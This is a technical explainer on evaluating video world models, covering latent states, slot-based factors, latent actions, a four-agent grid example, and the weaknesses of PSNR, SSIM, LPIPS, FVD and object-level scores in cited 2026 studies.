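# Evaluating Video World Models: Prediction Accuracy, Factor-Entity Correspondence and Their Pitfalls

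## What a video world model learns and what an evaluation has to show

A video world model is a neural network trained on video to predict the next frame, or an internal code for that frame, from one or more earlier frames. It often also takes an action as input, such as a motor command or a key press. Engineers build these models largely for planning. A robot's controller can run many candidate movements through the model, compare the predicted results and carry out only the best one. Others use the models to train a control program on predicted instead of real experience, or to turn a single picture into a playable scene.

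The idea of a world model is older than video models. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that a neural network could learn a compressed version of an environment, and that an agent could train entirely inside the simulations this network produced. The term has since spread to systems with different purposes. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow reading, in which a world model must predict what would follow if an agent chose a given sequence of actions, from a broad one that includes anything that predicts or generates future states. Yu and colleagues regard both as legitimate, but object that researchers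 gather evidence suited to the broad reading and then discuss it as though it showed that a model met the narrow one.

### From frames to a latent state

Most world models have an encoder, which compresses the frames so far into a *latent state*, one or more lists of numbers that represent the scene at one moment. A dynamics network takes the latent state and the action and computes the latent state one step later. A decoder can turn a latent state back into a picture, though some models have no decoder and compare latent states instead of pictures. The latent state usually has to draw on several frames, because a single frame does not show how fast a ball is rolling or what has just gone behind a box. To predict further ahead, the model feeds its predicted state back into the dynamics network and repeats the step. Such a many-step prediction is called a *rollout*, and an error early in a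 rollout can make every later prediction wrong.

Large video generators, by contrast, keep no compact state, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*. The sequence of past frames serves as the state, and each new frame is added to it. An evaluator therefore has no small code to inspect and must judge mainly from the generated video whether the model represents cars and pedestrians separately.

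A model without an action input can only continue the video in some likely way. If a car is nearing a junction, the frames so far do not determine whether the driver will turn, so a model that must predict a single outcome will sometimes be wrong however well it has learned. An action input removes that ambiguity. It also lets the model predict the results of actions that were not taken, such as a turn the driver did not make, which a planner needs.

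### One code for the scene, or one per entity

An *entity* is a thing in the scene that can move or act on its own, such as a car, a player or a robot arm. World models differ in whether their latent state is divided by entity. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) compares models including LeWM, which encodes the whole frame in a single vector, and DINO-WM, which keeps one vector for each image patch. DINO-WM's state is divided by place rather than by entity, so a car that crosses the picture passes from one patch's vector to the next. Other models split the state into *factors*, separate parts that should each stand for one entity.

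If a model represents objects separately, a planner could change the part that stands for a cup without changing the rest, and a network that has learned how one car moves could apply that knowledge to other cars. Kim (2026) lists easier intervention, inspection and search among the advantages in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*. Kim also warns that such decompositions may fail in cluttered scenes or with fluids and deformable objects, and that not everything useful for control corresponds neatly to an object.

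Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced slot attention, a widely used way to get factors, in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. The factors it produces are called *slots*. An image network first produces feature vectors for the locations in the picture. The method then draws a chosen number of slots, which are also vectors, at random from a common distribution. In each round, it scores how well every slot fits every location and rescales the scores so that the slots' shares of each location add up to one. The slots therefore compete, since one can gain a larger share of a location only if others lose some of theirs. A small recurrent network then updates each slot from an average of the features, weighted by that slot's shares. After about three rounds, the slots have typically settled on different regions, and each slot's shares, drawn as an image, form a mask.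 Training needs no object labels, since the network can learn by rebuilding the picture from its slots.

Because the slots start out random and interchangeable, any slot can end up on any object. Slot 2 may hold a red car in one image and the road in another. A tester therefore has to match slots to objects before scoring anything and, in video, check that the pairing lasts from frame to frame. Competition between slots also doesn't guarantee a sensible division. In a simulated task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a goal, Nazirjonov and colleagues found that one slot encoder, SlotContrast, gave the agent, the block and the goal a slot each. Another, VideoSAUR, split objects across slots and mixed them with the background.

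### Latent actions

Robot logs often include the actions, but video from the web almost never does. A *latent action* is a small code that stands in for the missing action and represents what changed between two successive frames. An *inverse dynamics model* infers the latent action from both frames, and a *forward dynamics model* predicts the second frame from the first frame and the latent action. The two networks train together to reduce the difference between the predicted second frame and the real one.

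Without a further constraint, this scheme allows perfect prediction even if neither network learns how anything moves. The inverse model has the next frame as input, so it can copy that frame into the latent action, and the forward model can copy it out again. Schmidt and Jiang (2023) argue in *Learning to Act without Actions* that the latent action should be too small to hold a frame. The forward model already has the current frame, so a small latent action is most useful when it carries only what that frame leaves undetermined. In a deterministic environment, the agent's own action is a very short description of that missing information, so a tight size limit should push the latent action towards the true one.

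*From Video to Control* (2026), a survey of robot learning from video, describes two ways researchers impose the limit. They either make the latent action one entry from a short list, or leave it continuous and penalise the amount of information it carries. Google DeepMind's Genie, the model that made latent actions prominent, uses a list of eight codes. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained the model on 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games, with no record of the keys the players pressed. A user plays by choosing one of the eight codes at each frame, and has to discover what each code does.

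Keeping the code small does not fully prevent the latent action from encoding things unrelated to the action. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, proved for a simplified linear model that when unrelated things such as the background vary enough, the best predictor always encodes some of that variation in the latent action. They then tested a full-sized model on robot video, giving the inverse model a current frame with one robot and a next frame with a different robot making the same movement. The forward model, starting from the first robot, generated something close to the second.

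### Four agents on a grid

The running example is a video of a grid of 8 by 8 cells, seen from directly above. Four agents, red, green, blue and purple, each occupy a cell, and an arrow on each agent shows which way it faces. At every step each agent turns left, turns right, moves forward one cell or stays still, and all four act at once. An agent that tries to move into a wall or another agent stays where it is. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a simulated grid of this kind in *Factored Latent Action World Models* to test a model that infers a separate latent action for each factor.

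Crowded video is hard to model because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and this small grid has the same problem. Four agents with four actions each have 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 joint actions, and eight agents would have 65,536. A single latent action for the whole scene has to distinguish all of these combinations. With one latent action per agent, the model has only four kinds of change to learn and can reuse them for every agent. Some actions are also ambiguous. If red tries to move forward but green is in the way, the video looks the same as if red had chosen to stay still, and no method can tell the two cases apart from the frames before and after the action alone.

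### Three separate questions

To test whether a model predicts the next frame, the tester holds back a recorded frame, runs the model on the frames before it and compares its prediction with the recorded frame. In a latent action model, the inverse model needs the held-back frame to infer the latent action. The comparison then measures how well the inverse model and the prediction model together rebuild the frame, which is easier than predicting it.

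*Factor-entity correspondence* means that each factor represents a single agent, each agent has a single factor, and these pairings stay the same throughout the clip. If the factor that represents the red agent at the start represents the purple agent by the end, correspondence has failed, even if factors and agents match one-to-one in every frame.

**Does the prediction change correctly when one agent's action changes?** The *action response* is how the outcome changes when an agent takes a different action from the same state. Suppose red faces an empty cell and stays still. Changing its action to "move forward" should shift red by one cell and, in most positions, leave the prediction for the other three agents unchanged. But if red was blocking blue's path, red's move may let blue through a step later, and a correct model has to predict that too.

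A model can predict accurately even if its factors don't correspond to individual agents. For example, its first factor might hold the positions of both the red and green agents, its second those of blue and purple, and its other two nothing useful. Every position is still in the latent state, so a forward model with access to all the factors can put every agent in the right cell, and its frames can match the recording pixel for pixel. But a user who wants to steer only the red agent has no factor that represents it alone. One variant that Wang, Shi and colleagues built merged agents in this way and predicted almost as well as their main model.

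A model could have one factor per agent, each holding the right position in every frame, and still ignore the agents' actions. This can happen if the agents in its training video always walked forward when the cell ahead was free and turned left when it was not. The current frame then determines the next one, so the recorded actions that the model also receives add no information, and nothing in training forces the network to use them. The model passes on prediction and correspondence, but when a tester sets red's action to "stay still" with an open cell ahead, it still moves red forward.

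*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that in many visual control tasks, the next observation follows largely from visual inertia, repetitive movement and the tendencies of the controller that produced the data. A model can therefore have a low error while barely reacting to its action input. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (Gaggar, Berry and Murphey, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem in simulated robot tasks. A dynamics network trained only on successful demonstrations was about as accurate on the recorded path as one trained on demonstrations with random noise in the actions, but it was worse at predicting the effect of an altered action.

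If the grid agents had acted at random, their actions could not have been inferred from the video, and a model that ignored its action input would have failed at prediction. How much we can learn from a prediction score about a model's response to actions therefore depends on who was acting in the video and how varied their choices were. A model could also respond correctly to every change of action without factor-entity correspondence. For example, a model with one undivided latent state would have no separate factors to match to entities, but it could still respond correctly.

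### The ground truth each question needs

Ground truth is the known right answer that a tester compares with the model's output. The ground truth available from a simulator differs sharply from that available for ordinary video.

| Question | What the tester needs | On the simulated grid | On ordinary video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Later frames of the same clip | Available | Available |
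| Factor-entity correspondence | A mask or position for each entity in every frame, and its identity over time | The simulator records it | People or a separate tracking program must supply it |
| Action response | Action labels, and the outcomes of actions that nobody took | The tester resets the simulator and tries them | Usually no labels, and only one outcome for each moment |

The middle row already rules out a lot. Wang, Shi and colleagues could score correspondence on the grid because they had the agents' recorded positions, but for real driving footage they reported only prediction scores.

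Action response is more demanding still. With action labels, a tester can check whether a latent action matches what an agent did, but measuring a response requires comparing the outcomes of two actions, and a recording shows only one. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a world model for robots, proposes carrying out several alternative actions from the same initial state and comparing the predicted outcome of each with the real one. This requires resetting the world before each action. Gaggar and colleagues need the reset to be exact, and accept that this limits their test to simulation for now.

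Yu and colleagues explain that logged data can stand in for an experiment, and so partly avoid the need for a reset, if the log covers enough different actions and no hidden influence affected both the choice of action and the outcome. They think that fully instrumented simulators and many table-top robot set-ups meet both conditions. Video of people generally does not, because its "actions" are inferred by another learned model, so a wrong prediction may come from a wrong guess about the action as easily as from the world model.

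## Next-frame prediction error: how it is computed and what it misses

Mean squared error, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS score predicted video by comparing each predicted frame with the recorded frame for the same moment. FID and FVD instead compare a set of generated frames or clips with a set of real ones, without pairing each prediction with the recording of what happened.

### Comparing a frame with the recorded frame

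*Mean squared error* (MSE) is the average squared difference between the N pixel values of the recorded frame x and those of the predicted frame x̂:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) puts this error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR is better, and a perfect frame has an infinite one. Halving the error adds about 3 dB.

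*Structural similarity* (SSIM) compares the two frames through small windows, typically 11 pixels wide. For each window it uses the mean brightness μ, the variance σ² and the covariance between the two frames:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat x}+c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat x}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat x}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat x}^2+c_2)}$$

The constants c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.0009 keep the fraction stable where a window is dark or flat. Identical windows score 1, and the frame's score is the average over all windows.

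LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, runs both frames through a network trained to recognise images and compares the network's activations at several layers:

$$\text{LPIPS} = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{P_l}\sum_{p=1}^{P_l}\lVert \alpha_l\odot(f^l_p-\hat f^l_p)\rVert^2$$

Here f is the list of activations at position p of layer l, scaled to unit length, and P is the number of positions in that layer. The weights α come from people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked more like the original. A lower LPIPS is better.

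### Small objects

Suppose each agent in a frame of the 8 by 8 grid differs from the floor by 0.5. A model that leaves out the red agent but predicts everything else perfectly gets one cell in 64 wrong by 0.5, so its MSE is 0.25/64, or about 0.0039, and its PSNR is 24.1 dB. A second model that puts all four agents in the right cells but makes the whole frame brighter by 0.0625 gets the same MSE and PSNR, because the square of 0.0625 is also about 0.0039. A planner could work with the brighter frame, but it could not steer an agent that is missing from the prediction.

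Putting red in the wrong cell produces a larger error than deleting it, because both the cell where red should be and the cell where it was placed are then wrong. The PSNR falls to 21.1 dB. When a model's prediction of an agent's position is uncertain, leaving the agent out can therefore improve the score.

In real footage, the things that matter are often much smaller than a grid cell. If a ball 10 pixels square in a 1,280 by 720 pixel frame again differs from its background by 0.5, a prediction that omits the ball but is otherwise perfect scores 45.7 dB.

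SSIM does not reliably help. Suppose the floor has a brightness of 0.25 and each cell is 16 pixels wide. Only about one SSIM window in twenty overlaps the missing agent, so the frame without the agent scores above 0.95, as does the brightened frame. If the floor is black, the frame without the agent still scores above 0.95, but the same slight brightening pulls SSIM below 0.2 because its brightness term compares ratios. LPIPS also averages over positions. Each activation depends on a neighbourhood of pixels, so a missing agent affects more than one cell, but most of the frame still dilutes the error. Scoring each object separately avoids the dilution but requires masks or a tracker.

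### Blur

Suppose that red is about to step left or right with equal probability, and nothing in the earlier frames reveals which. A model that predicts one side is exactly right half the time and wrong in two cells the other half, so its expected error is half of 0.5/64, or 0.25/64. A model that predicts a half-strength agent in both cells is off by 0.25 in each of them whichever way red goes, so its error is always 2 × 0.0625/64, or 0.125/64. The blurred prediction has half the expected squared error of the sharp one, although a half-strength agent never appears in the real video.

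The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible next frames, weighted by their probabilities. A network trained on squared error therefore learns to blur whatever it cannot predict.

Averaging per-frame PSNRs can reverse the result. If the background adds an error of 0.0005 to both predictions, the sharp guess averages 26.9 dB and the smudge 26.1 dB, even though the smudge still has the lower mean squared error. The sharp guess scores higher because its near-perfect frames have very high PSNRs.

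Telling the model which action red took removes the ambiguity. In *MIRA*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) built a world model of the car-football game Rocket League that receives the recorded key presses of all four players. They describe the game as nearly deterministic once those key presses are known. They consider PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS suitable for short rollouts with a known reference, but not for a world model with many plausible futures. The ambiguity remains in video without action labels and in scenes where other agents act on their own.

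One remedy is to draw several futures from the model and score only the one closest to the recording. If red's model makes K sharp guesses at random, the expected error of the best is 0.5/64 × (1/2)^K, which is half the smudge's error at K = 3. But the tester has to generate K times as much video, and the score improves with K even though the model stays the same, so results with different K are not comparable. The discarded samples also don't affect the score, so a model that garbles every other sample does about as well with 100 samples as a flawless model does with 50.

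This remedy also works badly with many agents. If the four grid agents choose among their four actions at random, and every choice has a visible effect, 100 samples include the joint move that actually occurred about 32% of the time. With eight agents, the chance falls to about 0.15%.

LPIPS addresses the blur more directly, because a half-transparent agent usually produces activations unlike those of a solid agent or an empty floor. However, it relies on a network trained mostly on photographs, which may respond oddly to schematic scenes. LPIPS also still measures the distance to the single outcome that happened, so a sharp, reasonable prediction that turns out wrong scores poorly.

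### Comparing sets of videos

*Fréchet video distance* (FVD) drops the pairing. The tester runs every real and every generated clip through I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions, and keeps a list of 400 numbers for each clip. A Gaussian distribution summarises each set by its mean μ and covariance Σ, with r for real and g for generated, and FVD is the distance between the two:

$$\text{FVD} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

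The first term grows when the average generated clip differs from the average real one. The second grows when the generated clips vary too little, too much or in the wrong ways. Lower scores are better. *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) applies the same formula to features of single frames, so it cannot detect flicker. A model that picks left or right at random, in the correct proportions, can do well on FVD, whereas one that always produces smudges should not.

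FVD does not pair each predicted clip with its true continuation, so it does not measure whether the prediction fits its starting frame. If a perfect set of predicted clips were shuffled among the starting frames, FVD would not change because the set would be the same, but almost every clip would be wrong for its scene.

FVD also needs many clips. Luo, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond FVD*, measured how many clips the score needed to settle within 5% of its value at 5,000 clips. It needed 4,350 on UCF-101, a set of human action videos, and 4,700 on a set of hand gestures. Both figures are so close to 5,000 that FVD may still have been changing at that point. Many papers use far fewer clips. *Ctrl-Crash* (2025), a paper on generating car-crash videos, computes FVD on 200 generated clips and their 200 real counterparts, each a smaller number than I3D has features.

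### How much FVD depends on motion

Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, tested whether FVD detects bad motion or mainly bad individual frames. They made two damaged versions of each real clip. One had the same warp or blur in every frame, and the other had a newly drawn warp or blur of matching severity in each frame, so the picture wobbled. Individual frames were about equally damaged in both versions, since FID differed by at most 1.1% on any dataset. FVD was 16.8% higher for the wobbling version on UCF-101, but only 3.6% higher on a set of face videos. In one example, wobbling clips with slightly milder warping scored better than the steady ones (310.5 against 317.1, where lower is better).

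There is no correct amount by which FVD should rise, so Ge and colleagues compared it with the same formula applied to features from VideoMAE-v2, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled video. With these features, adding the wobble to warped clips raised the score about five times as much as it raised FVD. Further comparisons suggested that the way a network is trained matters most. I3D learned to name actions, which it can often do from one object, such as a saxophone for "playing saxophone".

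In another experiment they removed motion altogether. They generated 16,384 clips, replaced each with its first frame repeated 16 times, and searched for the 2,048 frozen clips that together gave the lowest (best) FVD. For the generator DIGAN, on time-lapse videos of the sky, the original moving clips scored 157.1, randomly chosen frozen clips 230.6 and the selected frozen clips 115.6. Nobody selects clips this way in ordinary use, and FVD did get worse when the frozen clips were chosen at random. But the experiment shows that better-looking frames can more than make up for having no motion. When FVD was computed with VideoMAE-v2 features, the selected frozen clips still scored about twice as badly as the moving ones.

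The bias can also reverse a comparison between real models. Ge and colleagues generated 128-frame sky videos with StyleGAN-V and with a variant whose motion collapsed into repeated patterns. FVD was lower, and therefore better, for the collapsed variant (172.7 against 190.8). With FVD computed from VideoMAE-v2 features fine-tuned on hand-gesture video, the variant scored 616.8 and the original 332.8, which matches what a viewer sees. Ordinary FVD ranked the two correctly on 16-frame clips.

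In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. They recreated the steady and wobbling clips of Ge and colleagues to find which directions respond to damaged appearance and which to flicker. For clips with flickering motion blur, the ten main appearance directions accounted for 66% of the I3D distance and the ten main flicker directions for 27%. With VideoMAE-v2, the shares were 18% and 61%. The shares can overlap, so they may not add up to 100%.

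Lee and Kim then repeated the analysis on clips from a text-to-video generator. With I3D, appearance again accounted for about twice as much of the distance as flicker (29% against 15%), while with VideoMAE-v2 each accounted for just under 10%. So the bias also occurs without artificial damage, though with either network most of the distance between generated and real video lay outside both groups of directions.

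### Proposed replacements for FVD

The alternatives change the features, the distance or both.

| Score | What the tester extracts | Distance between the two sets |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Image-classifier features of single frames | Fréchet |
| FVD | I3D features of clips | Fréchet |
| KVD | I3D features of clips | Maximum mean discrepancy |
| JEDi | V-JEPA features of clips | Maximum mean discrepancy |
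| FVMD | Velocities and accelerations of tracked points | Fréchet |

*Maximum mean discrepancy* compares how similar clips typically are within each set with how similar they typically are across the two sets, and does not assume Gaussian features. Luo and colleagues proposed JEDi, which uses this measure, after standard statistical tests rejected the Gaussian assumption for I3D features on all 11 datasets they tried. JEDi's features come from V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of a video in its own feature space. They used a version fine-tuned on hand gestures. The JEDi score stabilized after 700 to 800 clips.

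They also found that slightly blurring clips improved their FVD score, from 64.7 to 60.4, but worsened their JEDi score, from 0.41 to 0.63. A VideoMAE network, the kind of replacement that Ge and colleagues favoured, had the same weakness as FVD. Across several kinds of damage, JEDi agreed better than FVD with 20 human raters. However, the survey was small and used artificially damaged clips, and the raters agreed with one another only 54% of the time on the sky videos.

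FVMD measures motion directly by following points through each clip with a tracking network and comparing the distributions of their velocities and accelerations in real and generated video. *Learning Explicit Physical Parameter Control and Benchmarking for Video Generation* (2026) uses it alongside FVD, on the grounds that real motion seldom has abrupt changes in acceleration. *Temporal Realism Evaluation of Generated Videos Using Compressed-Domain Motion Vectors* (2025) takes motion from the displacement estimates that video compression already produces, which requires almost no extra computation. Neither approach compares each predicted clip with its own real clip, so if red and blue swap moves in every predicted clip, the overall distribution of velocities can stay the same.

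### One step and many steps

To measure *one-step error*, the tester gives the model true frames and scores only the next frame. *Rollout error* includes the mistakes the model makes when it predicts from its own output. If a grid model misplaces red in 2% of one-step predictions and never recovers from a mistake during a rollout, red is still in the right place after 50 steps in only 36% of rollouts.

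Huang, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) introduced *Nano World Models*, an open codebase for training small video world models. They gave a model of the shooting game Counter-Strike four true frames and had it generate the next 46, one at a time. LPIPS rose gradually over the rollout. The scene layout and camera movement held up, while details such as the weapon's appearance degraded. Using more denoising steps per frame lowered the error throughout.

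Over long rollouts, a paired score may rise partly because the video deteriorates and partly because it shows a plausible future that differs from the recorded one, so testers often switch to distributional scores for long videos. FVD on short windows misses slow decay, according to Wang, Chen and colleagues, who report that simpler video generators often collapse or swap identities after roughly 600 frames. *GeoSCope* (2026), which presents a driving world model, cuts each rollout into two-second chunks, computes FVD for each chunk and reports the average rise per chunk from the first to the last. This slope should be reported with the FVD values, because a model that is equally bad throughout has a slope of zero.

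### A floor and a ceiling

A score of 30 dB means little without the score of a trivial baseline, usually one that copies the last known frame as its prediction. On the grid, each agent that moves makes the copied frame wrong in two cells. If only red moves, copying scores 21.1 dB, while a model that deletes red scores 24.1 dB despite losing the only agent that moved. A useful predictor must beat copying, but doing so is weak evidence that a model is useful.

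*Persistence Floors* (2026) reports that only one of 20 recent world-model papers measured a floor with any trivial baseline of this kind. That paper's model forecast force on real-robot data 0.4 seconds ahead and scored 0.43 and 0.47, while assuming no change scored 0.23 and 0.31. The model therefore closed 26% and 23% of the distance between the floor and a perfect score of 1. Six of the other papers had no prediction score because their models were judged on completing tasks. Villegas and colleagues had already made this comparison in 2017, reporting that copying the last frame overtook their own video predictor in PSNR after the first few steps.

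*Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) introduces a stricter control for models that predict in feature space. The model gets a stretch of first-person video and has to pick the true continuation from 11 windows of the same video, so guessing succeeds one time in 11. The tester then repeats the test with the model's predictor switched off. Neighbouring moments of a video look alike, so the model can do well without predicting anything, and only the difference between the two results is due to the predictor.

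The encoder and decoder set the ceiling. Many world models use a ready-made pair and keep it frozen while the dynamics network trains. Even if the dynamics network predicts the next latent state perfectly, the decoder returns an imperfect picture. To find the ceiling, the tester encodes the true future frame, decodes it and scores the result. If this gives 30 dB (an MSE of 0.001) and the full model gets 27 dB (an MSE of 0.002), about half of the model's error would remain with perfect dynamics, assuming the two sources of error add up. If the encoder loses the red agent entirely, the ceiling for that frame is 24.1 dB, and a better dynamics network cannot restore the agent.

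Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, used this gap to compare encoders fairly. They trained the same dynamics network on robot video with six frozen encoders, three built to reproduce pixels and three to capture the content of a scene. The gap in SSIM was smaller for the content-based encoders, especially beyond the 10 frames the models saw in training.

Raw scores depended heavily on the size of the dynamics network. With a small network, a pixel-based encoder had an FVD of 6.8, worse than the 5.2 of a compressed version of the content-based V-JEPA 2.1. With a large network, the pixel-based encoder improved to 3.5, while V-JEPA 2.1 stayed at 5.2. Even with the large network, the pixel-based model was worse at recovering which action had been taken.

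### Actions inferred from the future

Next-frame prediction is a fair test of forecasting when a model uses recorded actions, because a planner also has its candidate action before the outcome occurs. A latent action model often infers its action from the true next frame instead, using its inverse model. Bruce and colleagues evaluated Genie this way, comparing the PSNR obtained with latent actions inferred from the real clip to the PSNR obtained with randomly drawn ones.

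In the left-or-right example, no forecast of red's step made without a hint can have an expected error below 0.125/64, or 27.1 dB. The inverse model receives the true next frame and can pass on a single bit, left or right, which is enough for the forward model to draw the frame perfectly. All of the improvement comes from that bit, so the score measures how well the two networks encode red's step, not how well they forecast it.

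The amount of information in the latent action therefore affects the score. If the grid agents act at random, their joint action takes 8 bits to specify. One of Genie's eight codes carries only 3 bits, so the frames will contain errors however well the forward model has learned. A larger code will raise the PSNR, but PSNR does not distinguish gains that come from a better description of what the agents did from gains that come from background detail leaking into the code, a failure that Lee, Cho and colleagues demonstrated with robot video. In a long rollout, the inverse model supplies a new latent action from the true video at every step, which can hide the drift that would appear if the forward model ran on its own.

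A tester can limit the problem by reporting the size of the latent action in bits per frame, and by adding a second score for which a separate network chooses the latent action from past frames only. Only this second score measures forecasting, but it will usually be lower and it brings back the blur problem, because the past does not determine what the agents will do. The distinction between the two scores matters most for footage such as driving videos, where prediction scores may be the only evidence.

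### What current papers report

*Nano World Models* is a good example of current practice because its protocol is so clearly described. Huang and colleagues evaluate on 256 fixed clips of four frames each. The model receives the first frame and the recorded actions, generates the other three frames, and is scored on those alone. They report PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID, and add FVD only for longer videos. Results for their released models cover five simulated tasks and one set of real robot videos, RT-1:

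| Dataset | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Maze | 36.74 | 0.984 | 0.019 | 9.66 |
| Wall | 34.05 | 0.994 | 0.010 | 2.64 |
| Rope | 31.63 | 0.953 | 0.056 | 35.20 |
| Granular | 26.08 | 0.917 | 0.073 | 40.05 |
| PushT | 33.19 | 0.982 | 0.016 | 13.63 |
| RT-1 | 24.36 | 0.787 | 0.180 | 35.08 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that performance is strongest in the simpler simulated domains. This may be right, but their tables don't include scores for copying the last frame or for reconstruction. A model that only copied its input would score highly on a maze with one small moving dot, and some of the error on RT-1 must come from the frozen encoder and decoder. The RT-1 score of 24.4 dB is also very close to that of the grid frame with a missing agent, so we cannot rule out from the score alone that something important has vanished.

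The scores also rank models differently. A diffusion model generates a frame by removing noise in steps, and its network can learn to output the clean frame, the noise or a mixture of the two. On RT-1, the version that outputs the clean frame had the best PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, but the mixture had a slightly better FID, 42.27 against 42.99, and became the default. On PushT, where a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block, one of five ways of feeding the action into the network had the best LPIPS but the worst FID.

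Small differences in FID are weak evidence here. With 256 clips and three generated frames each, the calculation uses 768 frames, fewer than the 2,048 features that describe each frame, so the covariance estimate is incomplete. Small samples also tend to inflate Fréchet distances. Models tested on the same clips share much of this inflation, so a large gap between them can still be meaningful, but these FID values are not comparable with those from a paper that used thousands of clips. Huang and colleagues have released their code, evaluation scripts and trained models, so anyone can add the missing floor and ceiling without training a model.

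## Checking entities in the generated video

Most large video generators have no slots or other per-entity factors to inspect, but a tester can still follow each car or cup through the generated video and check that it is still there, is still the same object, and has the right position and shape.

The tester has the model generate a video from an image or a few starting frames, usually with a text instruction or a list of actions. Separate vision models then find the objects in the video. SAM 2, which most of the tests below use, takes a box or point on an object in one frame and produces masks of that object's pixels in the later frames. Point trackers such as CoTracker3 follow individual points on a surface. The tester then compares the masks and tracks with the true video, or with a physical constraint that always holds, such as a bus keeping the same length.

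In *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test*, Fan, Chi and colleagues (2026) check entities in generated videos using 609 robot-manipulation samples. They mask the robot arm, the handled object and the background separately, and measure how consistent each region's appearance stays over time. A motionless video would score perfectly on this, so they also track the gripper and the object in the generated and real videos and measure the distance between each one's generated and real paths.

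In *WFM-Eval*, Khose, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count four kinds of error for each object. An object can appear when the recording has no such object, vanish while the recording still shows it, drift too far from its recorded position, or jump between frames. Separate counts can show that a model has improved on one kind of error and got worse on another. On one set of humanoid-robot clips, NVIDIA's Cosmos Predict2.5 produced 52% more objects that weren't in the recording than its predecessor did, but it placed objects more steadily.

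### Error on the object's own pixels

The simplest object-level score is the mean squared error from the previous section, restricted to one object's pixels. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, define it for a robot arm. The paper later appeared under the name WorldGym, with a longer author list, as Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026), *WorldGym*. If M_t is the set of arm pixels in frame t, and the video has H frames, the score is

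$$\text{MSE}_{\text{arm}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\frac{1}{|M_t|}\sum_{p\in M_t}(x_{t,p}-\hat{x}_{t,p})^2$$

The frame without the red agent and the slightly brighter frame have the same error over the whole grid. On the red agent's cell alone, the error is 0.25 for the frame without the agent and about 0.0039 for the brighter frame.

A mask that covers the agent's region in both the recording and the generated video catches leftover copies and missing agents. With a mask from the recording alone, a model that draws the red agent in the right cell but leaves a copy in the old one gets a perfect score. If the mask comes only from the generated video, a vanished agent has no pixels to average.

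Quevedo and colleagues generated 128 videos from the recorded actions of a real robot, and a person marked whether each looked the same as the original. Every video with an error below 0.02 was a good match. Across all the videos, though, MSE, SSIM and LPIPS each correlated with the human verdicts at only about 0.4.

They also define the score for handled objects, but they report results only for the arm. The arm is easier to predict because its position follows almost directly from the commands, whereas an object moves only through contact. The failures they show involve objects, including an orange that disappears and an object that turns into something else. A low arm error is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks the objects the arm touches.

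### Hiding a process while it continues

A video generator can keep a cup on a table indefinitely by copying most of each frame from the one before. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) hides an object while something is happening to it, so that copying is not enough. Its benchmark, Stevo-Bench, has 225 tasks in six categories, ranging from burning and pouring to collisions and animal behaviour.

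Each task supplies an image and a text prompt. The prompt describes the start of a process, such as a hand tipping over the first domino, and then an interruption of the view by a sheet of cardboard, a curtain or a light going out. For models that accept camera commands, the tester turns the camera away and back, for example 30 steps right and 30 steps left. When the dominoes come back into view, more of them should have fallen.

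Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images and text), then answers five yes-or-no questions about each video: whether the process started, whether the object went out of view, whether the process continued while hidden, whether everything that happened was physically possible, and whether the scene was consistent before and after. A video succeeds only if all five answers are yes. The table gives the results in per cent, with the camera-controlled models in the last four rows.

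| Model | Continued while hidden | Consistent | Physically plausible | Success on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 17.4 | 66.5 | 82.6 | 8.7 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13.1 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 8.1 |
| WAN 2.2 | 7.7 | 58.4 | 52.0 | 0.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 4.1 | 59.1 | 42.1 | 0.9 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 1.4 | 67.1 | 68.5 | 0.5 |
| Genie 3 | 2.9 | 27.3 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.0 | 88.2 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
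| LingBot-World | 3.4 | 76.3 | 40.7 | 0.0 |
| GEN3C | 0.0 | 82.4 | 30.6 | 0.0 |

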